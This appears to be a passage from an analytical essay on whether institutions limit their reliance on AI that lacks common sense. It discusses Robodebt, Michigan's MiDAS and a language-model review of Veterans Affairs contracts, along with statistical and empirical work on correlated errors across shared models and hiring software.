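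As a hypothetical example, if an AI saves an institution $20 a case, errs in 5% of cases and causes $2,000 of harm per mistake, the expected harm is $100 a case, five times the saving. An institution that bears a tenth of that harm (*f* = 0.1) loses $10 a case and still gains $10 overall. The error rate would have to double for it to break even. If mistakes bring in money, as when an agency collects a debt that nobody owes, *f* can be negative, and the institution gains from its errors until someone makes it repay the money.

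Narayanan and Kapoor accept the general point. They say that American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety because others bore the consequences, and that such competition ends when regulation makes the companies bear them. Their optimism about AI therefore depends a good deal on regulators acting in time.

A model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo helps explain how mediocre a machine can be and still be adopted. In the model, automation displaces workers from the tasks that machines take over, but it also raises productivity, which increases demand for workers in other tasks. Displacement happens whenever the machine is even slightly cheaper, while the productivity gain depends on how much cheaper it is. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough to adopt, so that it displaces workers without raising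 productivity much. For example, software that handles a claim for $19 would replace a clerk who does it for $20, but would save the office only $1 per claim.

An office that ignores the harm to claimants may also count software as cheaper when it is more expensive. Once the clerks have gone, the office has fewer people who know what an ordinary claim looks like. So far there is little sign of large-scale so-so automation by AI. Yotzov and colleagues found little gain in productivity but also little loss of jobs. Bonney and colleagues found that employment tended to fall in firms that had built AI into their business functions, though this is only a correlation.

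Competition can make waiting for better evidence expensive. A firm that keeps its clerks while it studies the AI's error rate has higher costs than a rival that replaces them without studying it. Public agencies rarely have rivals, but a finance ministry that wants savings by the next budget can put similar pressure on them.

Language models add a problem that older software did not have. A colleague who writes a clear, well-organised memo has usually understood the case, because confused people tend to write confused memos. But a language model can write equally well whether its answer is right or wrong. Dennett worried that people would overestimate how much machines understand, and this mistake is very easy to make when a machine gives reasons for its answers.

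Many institutions try to solve these problems by having a person approve each output. A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each one, which may not be enough time to open the file. Agreeing takes a click, while disagreeing may require a written explanation and a conversation with a supervisor. Even a sceptical reviewer with no automation bias would end up approving most cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt this form of control, expecting it either to turn the reviewer into a "rubber stamp" or to lose out to something cheaper and less safe. They prefer audits, continuous monitoring and automatic stops, which don't rely on one person's attention to every case.

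### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed the Robodebt scheme to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The minister for social services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, according to a summary of the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spread a person's income for the year evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for the fortnights spent on benefits. If the average was higher than the reported income, the difference could result in a debt.

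Suppose someone was out of work for the first half of the year and correctly reported earning nothing, then found a job that paid A$2,000 a fortnight and stopped claiming. Averaging their A$26,000 income over the year puts A$1,000 into every fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming. Anyone who knew when the job began would see the mistake. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who wrote a report for the royal commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that the method assumed stable earnings through the year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

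The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, as Community Legal Centres Australia reports in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

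By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Community Legal Centres Australia adds that oversight agencies held several inquiries and that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual appeals. But a successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt, and the government kept using the method for everyone else. In November 2019, while facing a Federal Court challenge, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

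The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, described averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable" in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). This is a serious problem for premise 2, because officials could have found the weakness by checking the method by hand against one student's payslips. They gave the method authority anyway, and for a time each false debt looked like money owed to the government.

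### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency was short of money when it automated its search for fraud. The state's unemployment rate had peaked at 15.3% in the Great Recession, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024). The state auditor had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years. The agency hired private companies to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS).

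From October 2013, MiDAS itself made findings of fraud rather than only flagging suspicious claims, and it did so for both new claims and old ones dating back as far as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. No employee double-checked its findings, and large fines followed automatically, as the state later acknowledged (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, 2024).

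A human examiner would know that two records can disagree because an employer made a typing error or a claimant misread a form, and that neither is fraud. The examiner might also suspect that a person who had claimed benefits six years earlier had since moved and never received the letter. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to notify accused people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

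The agency's own review covered 62,784 fraud accusations against 49,910 people and reversed 85% of them, as Michigan Building Trades reported in *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). That rate may apply only to cases a computer decided alone. The state had earlier acknowledged a 93% error rate for findings that no human reviewed. The often-quoted 92% figure is weaker evidence because it comes from appeals, and people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

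The automatic findings ended in August 2015, the year claimants filed a class action. The State of Michigan (2022) agreed in October 2022 to settle that case for $20 million, on top of earlier refunds. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that a judge gave final approval in January 2024 and that the state legislature provided the money. InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports that four claimants in a separate suit settled with the contractors behind the system for that amount. MiDAS had cost about $47 million. If liability is meant to make the builders of such systems careful, it came late here and, at least in the contractors' case, was small compared with the system's price.

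### An AI review of Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025, a Trump administration order gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, assigned Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The investigative news outlet ProPublica reported that on his second day in the job, Lavingia finished the first version of a tool that used language models to find inessential contracts.

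Lavingia said there were 90,000 contracts, too many to read in the time allowed, but the department puts the number at 76,000. The tool sent roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract to older OpenAI models, with instructions to spare anything that involved direct patient care. The instructions included nothing about how the department works or which contracts the law requires. The models labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", Lavingia's word for ones the department could cancel.

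The models valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The tool got these values wrong because it did not use public databases that had the correct figures. In a closer look at the instructions, ProPublica found that the models had also mistakenly marked internet service and part of the department's own purchasing system as inessential. Doctors and nurses need a working network, even though the contract for it does not mention patients.

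Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw technology contracts at the Treasury under President Obama, told ProPublica that AI "gives convincing looking answers that are frequently wrong". Lavingia said of the tool, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

It is less clear that the department acted on the code's output. Lavingia and the department both say that employees reviewed the contracts before anyone cancelled them, and Lavingia says that staff corrected the errors. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The department says it cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, while Democratic members of a Senate committee counted 655, according to a later ProPublica report. Both totals are far below 2,000 even though they include some contracts unrelated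 to the tool, which suggests that people rejected or at least did not act on much of the list. Nobody has published a count of the veterans affected.

The review also may not have been thorough. Many people inside the department told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia's tool existed, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract in 255 characters or fewer. Under those conditions, a reviewer could save an obviously vital contract but would struggle to explain why a hospital needs a particular blood analysis.

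It is unclear whether the department stopped using the tool and, if so, why. DOGE dismissed Lavingia after a magazine interview about the work. ProPublica reported that the department declined to say whether it would keep using the tool, and that two senators asked its inspector general to investigate the cancellations. Lavingia had by then published the code, and thought it would have been "cool if the entire federal government used this script".

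### What the older cases can show about language models

Robodebt relied on an average, and MiDAS applied checks that its contractors had programmed. Neither was a language model, but both show that a government can give a process with no common sense almost complete authority over people's money and keep it in place for years, even when the process works badly.

Well-known failures can't show how often institutions give authority to unreliable AI. Royal commissions and class actions follow disasters, while an agency that tries a poor system and drops it leaves little trace. When Veterans Affairs paused its program for proposing disability ratings, the decision got a brief mention in a news story. A fair count would need to include many such cases, and nobody seems to have made one.

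They also don't show that a language model would have made the same mistakes. If asked, a good current model would probably point out that averaging is unfair to a student with a summer job, so the critics of ungrounded AI are describing something much more capable than Robodebt. But a fixed calculation is easy to check and to challenge as a whole, because a lawyer can show a court the formula and explain what is wrong with it. A language model's answer may change with the wording of the file, as the car wash tests suggest, so a claimant may find it harder to prove that the method is at fault and not just one decision.

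The older systems also had no impressive test results. If officials were willing to rely on arithmetic that failed on ordinary cases, they will probably resist a system that passes the bar exam less, even if it gets some of the same people's cases wrong.

### How far premise 2 survives

Premise 2 holds fairly well where a mistake is easy to see, easy to trace and expensive for the institution that made it, as with self-driving cars and aviation. The survey evidence also suggests most businesses still use AI in limited ways. The premise holds much less well in welfare, debt collection and other work where each mistake harms one person who may not know how to object. The Veterans Affairs review falls in between, because people seem to have rejected many of the tool's suggestions but did so under severe time pressure.

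But the risk-lowering argument holds only if institutions cut delegation by a larger factor than the error rate grows, so some caution is not enough. An institution that bears a tenth of the harm may see no reason to cut delegation at all, and Robodebt ran for three years after criticism became widespread. How much authority institutions withhold therefore depends at least as much on who bears the harm from errors as on the system's common sense. If the Australian government had owed immediate compensation for every false debt, it would have had a strong reason to check the averaging in 2015.

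## How shared models turn separate errors into one failure

Premise 3 of the risk-lowering argument is that errors in different institutions are mostly separate. If so, when a bank's bad AI system wrongly refuses some loans, its rivals lend to those customers instead, and the damage stays small. But the rivals may use the same system and make the same errors. Institutions can also fail together for reasons unrelated to a system's judgement.

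### Outages, correlated judgement and contagion

Suppose 50 hospitals send their scans to one AI service. If its servers go down, all 50 lose it at once. This shared outage would happen even if the system had perfect common sense. If the servers keep running but the system misreads a certain kind of scan, all 50 hospitals make the same mistake, which is correlated judgement. In contagion, one failure causes the next, as when a hospital closes its emergency room and the extra patients overwhelm its neighbour.

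In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) review definitions of systemic risk from finance, including one that describes successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. They think AI can also spread failure in other ways. A single widely used model can carry the same biased output into hiring, lending and content moderation, and models from different suppliers can fail together if their developers used similar data or designs.

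*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical cases that show how correlated judgement differs from contagion. In the first, five AI agents in a fraud detection system all derive from one base model. Criminals find a pattern of language that the base model misclassifies, so all five agents miss the fraud without any of them misleading another, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. In the second, one agent in a manufacturing company misreads the format of a number and passes the error on. Later agents, which may reason sensibly from what they receive, reorganise the factory and book a fleet of trucks for goods nobody needs.

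The remedies differ too. A backup supplier protects against a shared outage, and a check between one step and the next can stop contagion. A backup helps against correlated judgement only if it gets different cases wrong. The concession matters most for correlated judgement, because a lack of common sense is a fault of judgement.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed around the world, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had technical problems. Many people suspected a connection. The top US intelligence official said the disruptions were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*).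 The government and the companies also said they had no evidence linking the outages (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

The known causes of the outages look separate. Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that Microsoft blamed a defect in a July server fix, combined with a surge of traffic while nearly 14% of capacity was already offline. The FAA's early findings pointed to two sites that flooded its network with data, including one where a contractor had been installing a new router. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and the NSA said its trouble came during routine maintenance.

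Institutions did fail together within some of these events. In a shared outage, everyone who relied on Microsoft's email lost it at once. In a case of contagion, the bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online transactions at several other large banks, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026). But there is no sign that the Microsoft outage and the banking delays were connected. Independent failures sometimes cluster by chance, so several in one week are weak evidence of a common cause.

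The outages may still have been partly linked. AI tools had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. The director of national intelligence said this patching had caused the NSA's outage. The patching explains the Microsoft outage less well, since that defect dates from July, although Microsoft didn't say what the original fix was for. Hanson points out that no federal agency has published an account examining the outages together, so "no evidence of a link" is a weaker finding than it would be after a joint investigation.

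None of the reported causes was a shared error of judgement by AI. The outages were also obvious to anyone trying to board a plane, whereas a wrongly rejected loan application is hard to tell from a correct rejection.

### What correlation does to the number of errors

Suppose *N* institutions face the same kind of case and each gets it wrong with probability *p*. On average, *Np* of them err, whether or not their errors are connected. But a connection between the errors changes the variance, which measures how far the number of errors tends to stray from that average.

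Each score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If the correlation between any two institutions' errors is *r*, each pair also has a covariance of *r* *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of a total is the sum of all the separate variances plus the covariances, with each pair counted twice. There are *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, so:

variance of the number of errors = *N* *p*(1 − *p*) [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

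The standard deviation is the square root of this. For 100 institutions that each err 5% of the time, it comes to:

| Correlation (*r*) | Average number of errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 21.8 |

Suppose 100 institutions each have a 5% chance of error. If their errors are independent, the number that err is nearly always between 0 and 12, and the chance that all 100 err is about 1 in 10^130. If their errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 95% chance that none err and a 5% chance that all 100 do.

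If 71 of the 100 institutions use one system and the other 29 each use their own, the correlation is about 0.5. (The formula still works if *r* is the average over all pairs.) In that case, there is a 5% chance that at least 71 institutions fail on the same kind of case. If only 32 institutions share a system, the correlation is about 0.1, which already more than triples the standard deviation.

Adding institutions doesn't solve the problem. Dividing the number of errors by *N* gives the share of institutions that err, and the variance of that share is:

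*p*(1 − *p*) [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]

As *N* grows, the term divided by *N* shrinks toward zero, leaving a minimum variance of *r* *p*(1 − *p*). If errors are independent, going from 100 institutions to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation of the share from 2.2 percentage points to 0.2. At a correlation of 0.5, it falls only from 15.5 points to 15.4. Making the shared system more accurate does lower the minimum, because it reduces *p*.

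Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 institutions average out their errors about as well as two independent ones would. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* (2026) applied this measure to five language models voting on the same question and found them worth about 1.6 independent ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when models pool their answers and every pair is equally correlated, adding models pushes the group's error rate towards a limit that may be above zero.

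If every error did the same harm, correlation wouldn't change the total harm over many years, since the average stays at five. Correlation matters when errors are worse in combination. An applicant wrongly refused by one lender can try another. If three lenders each make that mistake 5% of the time, the chance that all three refuse the applicant is 1 in 8,000 if their errors are independent and 1 in 20 if they are perfectly correlated. Similarly, an appeals tribunal that can cope with errors from five offices may be overwhelmed by errors from 71.

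Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give a good reply to the lending example in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm, because when the algorithm underrates one person, someone else gets the job. They think roughly the same is true of loans and college places. Sharing may change which people miss out, but they see no general reason to expect it to exclude more of them.

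The reply doesn't work for welfare benefits. A benefits office is supposed to pay everyone who qualifies, so when it wrongly rejects a bereaved applicant, nobody else receives the grant instead. The same is true in medicine, where missing one patient's diagnosis doesn't help another patient get a correct one. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their result changes if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

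### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

In the arithmetic above, sharing a system leaves the average number of errors unchanged. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing can also make decisions worse on average, even without an unusual shock and even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

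In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms take turns in random order, each hiring the remaining candidate it ranks highest. A firm can rank candidates using its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

Say there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. These values are invented, and the rest follows from the Mallows model, one of the ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which a list is less likely the more pairs of candidates it has in the wrong order. A firm's hire is then worth, on average:

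| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it and get 6.18, but they would have got 6.21 if both had kept their evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make everyone's journey longer.

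The algorithm improves the first hire from 7.14 to 7.36. But the firm that hires second must take the next name on the same list, who is worth only 5.00 on average, no better than a random pick from the three. If both firms use evaluators, the second hire is worth 5.27, partly because a fresh opinion sometimes picks a good candidate whom the first firm overlooked, and partly because a less accurate first firm leaves better people behind. The loss on the second hire is slightly bigger than the gain on the first. The average is highest, at 6.26, when only one firm uses the algorithm, but neither firm wants to be the one without it.

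The effect in this example is tiny and fragile. If the algorithm puts the best candidate first 61% of the time instead of 60%, both firms are better off sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in another case with three candidates, but in an example with three firms the average fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. They also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm can do better by using the same list as its competitor than by using an equally accurate list of its own. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) reaches a more favourable result from the applicants' side. More correlation makes the outcome more efficient, although it can increase inequality if rankings are more correlated for one group than for another.

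Raghavan now thinks that critics have overstated the danger. He and Hedden cite a later result that if firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and usually the gap is much smaller. Firms have a reason to look for good people their rivals have overlooked, because finding them is profitable. In a market that Hedden and Raghavan simulated, an algorithm that averaged the estimates of many others chose slightly better candidates than those algorithms did separately, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. But they doubt that anyone could build the averaging algorithm in practice, because it would need the information that each firm now gathers for itself.

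These market corrections are much weaker for a government, because no rival agency profits by finding the eligible people whom a benefits office has turned away.

### Shared training as a common cause

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result applies to any shared list, even one that a sensible person wrote. Linking correlated errors to grounding needs a further argument about where the errors come from.

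Two clerks in different cities might each receive an application from someone who has just been given money for a funeral. Each clerk can phone the applicant and ask what the money was for. They will sometimes get it wrong, perhaps because one is tired or the other believes a forged letter, but these errors are unrelated. If two AI systems replaced the clerks and had only the bank records, which don't show what the deposit was for, each would have to guess based on what its training made most likely. If both had learned from much the same text, they would probably make the same guess.

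When errors vary in size, as when offices overestimate an income, each office's error can be treated as the sum of a part common to all offices and an unrelated part of its own. The correlation between offices' errors is then the common part's share of the total variance. If both parts have a variance of 3, the correlation is 0.5. If telephone calls replace some of the common guesswork with facts and cut the common part's variance to 1, the correlation falls to 0.25 and the decisions improve. An office could also lower the correlation by adding random noise to its decisions, but that would make them worse, so independence is useful only when it comes from information.

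The pattern of AI errors is consistent with a common cause. In Opper's car wash test, the wrong answers all contained much the same reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a multiple-choice question usually picked the same wrong option. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to misjudge the same quantities in the same direction. It detected no greater similarity among models from one family than among models from different families. If so, buying a second model from another company may do little to make the errors independent.

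However, models may make the same errors because some cases are hard, rather than because the models share training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed two large sets of test results, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and in some cases they agreed slightly less than expected.

This doesn't settle the matter either, because the only evidence that a question is hard may be that these same models fail it. Jo and colleagues show the problem with 40 models of one type, called random forests, which predict people's incomes. Analysed alone, the 40 don't seem unusually correlated, because any question they all get wrong looks hard. The correlation appears once the comparison includes other types of model that get some of those questions right. An institution could likewise compare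 its models with experienced clerks. If the clerks get a case right and every model gets it wrong, the case wasn't too hard, and the models probably share a fault.

### Human institutions also make the same mistakes

Human decision-makers are less independent than the example of the two clerks suggests. Hedden and Raghavan object that the theoretical models assume independent errors, although people share a culture, biases and much of their information. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with a foreign accent. An applicant with a foreign accent may therefore meet the same prejudice at ten firms, even if none of them uses hiring software.

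Governments also correlate their employees' decisions on purpose, because people in the same position ought to get the same answer. A national benefits agency, for example, gives every clerk the same manual. If the manual counts all deposits as income, honest clerks across the country will reject a bereaved applicant whose deposits weren't income. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one unreliable method nationwide, which made its errors about as uniform as a language model's would have been.

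How much AI adds to correlation therefore depends on what it replaces. In an agency that already follows one rigid rule, it may add nothing, and it could even help if the model detects exceptions that the rule didn't cover. In hiring, lending or medicine, where thousands of people now use their own judgement, the increase could be large. AI may also make fewer errors. Suppose 100 human offices err 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.1, while the AI that replaces them errs 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.5. The average number of errors falls from 10 to 5, but the standard deviation rises from about 10 to 15.5. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is for many offices to fail at once.

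### What local data can restore

Many institutions connect their model to their own files, so that it can look up a customer's history or the local rules before it answers. This practice, called retrieval, gives offices with the same model different information. There is also more than one way to build an accurate model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research which found that, for many prediction tasks, equally accurate models disagree about particular people. A regulator could therefore ask institutions to use different models without always having to accept lower accuracy.

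Retrieval helps most when the shared error is a guess about a missing fact. If each office's file contains a note of why the money arrived, the models can use it instead of guessing. Retrieval helps much less if the models misread the files in the same way, for instance by treating every deposit as income whatever the note says. It also does little to make errors independent if all the offices search the same database, because an error there can affect them all. Even if retrieval makes errors less correlated, a good deal of risk may remain. If local data cut the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 in the example of 100 institutions, the standard deviation would fall from 15.5 to 7.2, still more than three times what it would be with independent errors.

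Feedback can also break up agreement among models. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models acted for the shippers, and prices, capacities and ratings responded to their choices. The models agreed to an extreme degree on the first day. Whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's rules and institutions, not on the models. A popular haulier runs short of trucks or raises its prices, which gives shippers a reason to look elsewhere. A wrongly rejected grant application produces no such feedback unless the applicant appeals.

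### Whether the missing body matters

Giving AI systems bodies, which people like Bongard think they need to be safe, would not prevent them from failing together if they shared a model. Each body would provide its own view of events, but the systems would interpret what they observed with the same habits. Suppose every benefits office got a robot that could meet applicants face to face, and all the robots ran the same model. If the model had learned to mistake grief for evasiveness, each robot would make that mistake in its own office. Rao gives the example of a faulty update that disables a whole fleet of Teslas, even though each car has a body and sensors.

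Conversely, two systems without bodies could err quite independently if their developers used different data and methods and each system could check the facts of its own cases. The argument therefore depends mainly on shared training and a lack of local facts, and little on the lack of a body. Those two conditions also make each other worse, because a model with no access to the facts has to rely on its training, and if other institutions' models had similar training, they will make the same guess. The concession makes correlated failure more likely only to the extent that a lack of common sense comes with these two conditions, and an institution can change both without giving its system a body.

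## Evidence of correlated failure in models, hiring and markets

Similar training is a reason to expect two AI systems to make the same mistakes, but premise 3 could still be roughly true if they rarely do so in practice. This is easiest to check with multiple-choice tests, because hundreds of models have answered the same thousands of questions. There is much less evidence from real institutions.

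### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and how 349 models answered 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions that both got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right, even if their mistakes have nothing in common.

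Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree 33% of the time. When both models were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between the two.

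More accurate models agreed with each other more often. On Helm, the team's regression implies that two models from different companies agree about 52% of the time if each is one standard deviation less accurate than average, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy matters less, while coming from the same company adds 7 points and sharing a base architecture adds 8. Buying from a different company may help a little, but two very good models can still share many mistakes.

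Kim and colleagues' 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the formula for the variance of errors depends on how often two offices get the same case wrong. The figure therefore can't be used in the formula. If a decision has only two possible outcomes, such as paying or refusing a grant, two systems that are both wrong always give the same answer. The figure is some evidence that models have similar habits, but it doesn't measure how many offices would fail together.

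Accurate models may also agree more simply because they are better at ruling out absurd answers. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong option and two absurd ones. Weak models guess among all three, while strong models rule out the absurd ones. Two strong models that both miss the question will then pick the same option, even if their developers used different data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

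Jo and colleagues used these same two leaderboards to show that question difficulty explained much of the excess agreement. Like the random forests in their other test, OpenAI's models on Helm looked unrelated until the comparison included other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a statistical model with enough hidden factors can fully account for any pattern of agreement, so the measured excess always depends partly on the analyst's choices.

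If every available model fails on the same hard cases, offices that use them will fail together on those cases, whether or not shared training is the cause. The cause does matter when someone has to decide whether another model, or a person, would do better.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to tell from models' outputs which ones are likely to fail together. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the text, as a computer does to make a zip file. If compressing two models' answers together saves a lot of space, the answers share many patterns. To isolate how each model orders its text, they repeated the comparison with every answer scrambled and subtracted the part of the difference between models that remained after scrambling.

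Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on each of ten tests, after allowing for capability and similarity of meaning. The link was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Shared failure was about half as high among the most different pairs as among the most similar ones, but still higher than the researchers' chance baseline predicted. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether a group of models chosen for their differences on this measure makes better decisions.

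### Forecasts of real events

Many institutions have to judge future events, which, unlike test questions, have no answer yet. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes were already known but were left out of the prompts. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the effective sample size formula, three forecasters with errors this correlated are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

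The 0.77 correlation between the models' errors probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and both models in a pair face the same outcome. Two forecasters who know nothing and each write down a random number near 50% will both be about 50 points too low when the event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't. If half the events happen and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between their errors is 0.96, even though the forecasts are unrelated. Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research, but the comparison is fair only if the human figures come from similar yes-or-no questions.

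Spiro also tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open on Metaculus when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between October 2022 and February 2023, the website's combined human forecasts moved slightly towards the models' later forecasts. But most of this movement was towards the truth, and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero.

That result is weak evidence that people resist AI's errors. By Spiro's own calculation, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also covered only about the first two months of ChatGPT's public use, before any of the three models existed. And Metaculus users had little reason to copy a model, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than the best model's. A busy official with no record as a forecaster might behave differently.

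Before ChatGPT, people's errors on Metaculus varied across five subjects in nearly the same way as the models' errors. Both people and models overestimated the chance of events most on technology questions. Five subjects are too few to prove much, but the models may have learned their biases from what people had written. If so, replacing people with AI could leave many errors in the same direction while removing the few people who would have disagreed.

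### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence from real institutions concerns hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as trust, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier, not a language model, to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people already doing the job from that of random people in its database. The classifiers recommended 58% of applicants on average. Bommasani and colleagues count the other 42% as rejected, because a job attracted 2,404 applications on average and employers were unlikely to look at people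 the software hadn't recommended.

If every job independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would be recommended for none of them. The actual figure was 10%. For people who applied for ten jobs, the same calculation gives about 1 in 6,000, and the actual figure was 4%. This calculation is rough and may exaggerate the gap, because rejection rates vary between jobs and people have more reason to keep applying if they keep failing. But Bommasani and colleagues also calculated a baseline from the rejection rates of the particular jobs, and the actual figures were significantly higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

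Some of the gap would exist even if the software were perfect, because ten good, independent judges would all reject someone unsuited to all ten jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of the applicants' quality, so they can't tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani's team takes this as a sign that the extra rejections in their own results may be specific to employers that share a vendor. But the economists had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so even employers who agreed perfectly about what makes a good applicant would have looked independent.

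The records show one way a shared vendor can spread a mistake. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for any later application. If someone played badly because of a headache, those results would have affected every application they made through pymetrics during that period. Different models would then make related mistakes because they used the same misleading results.

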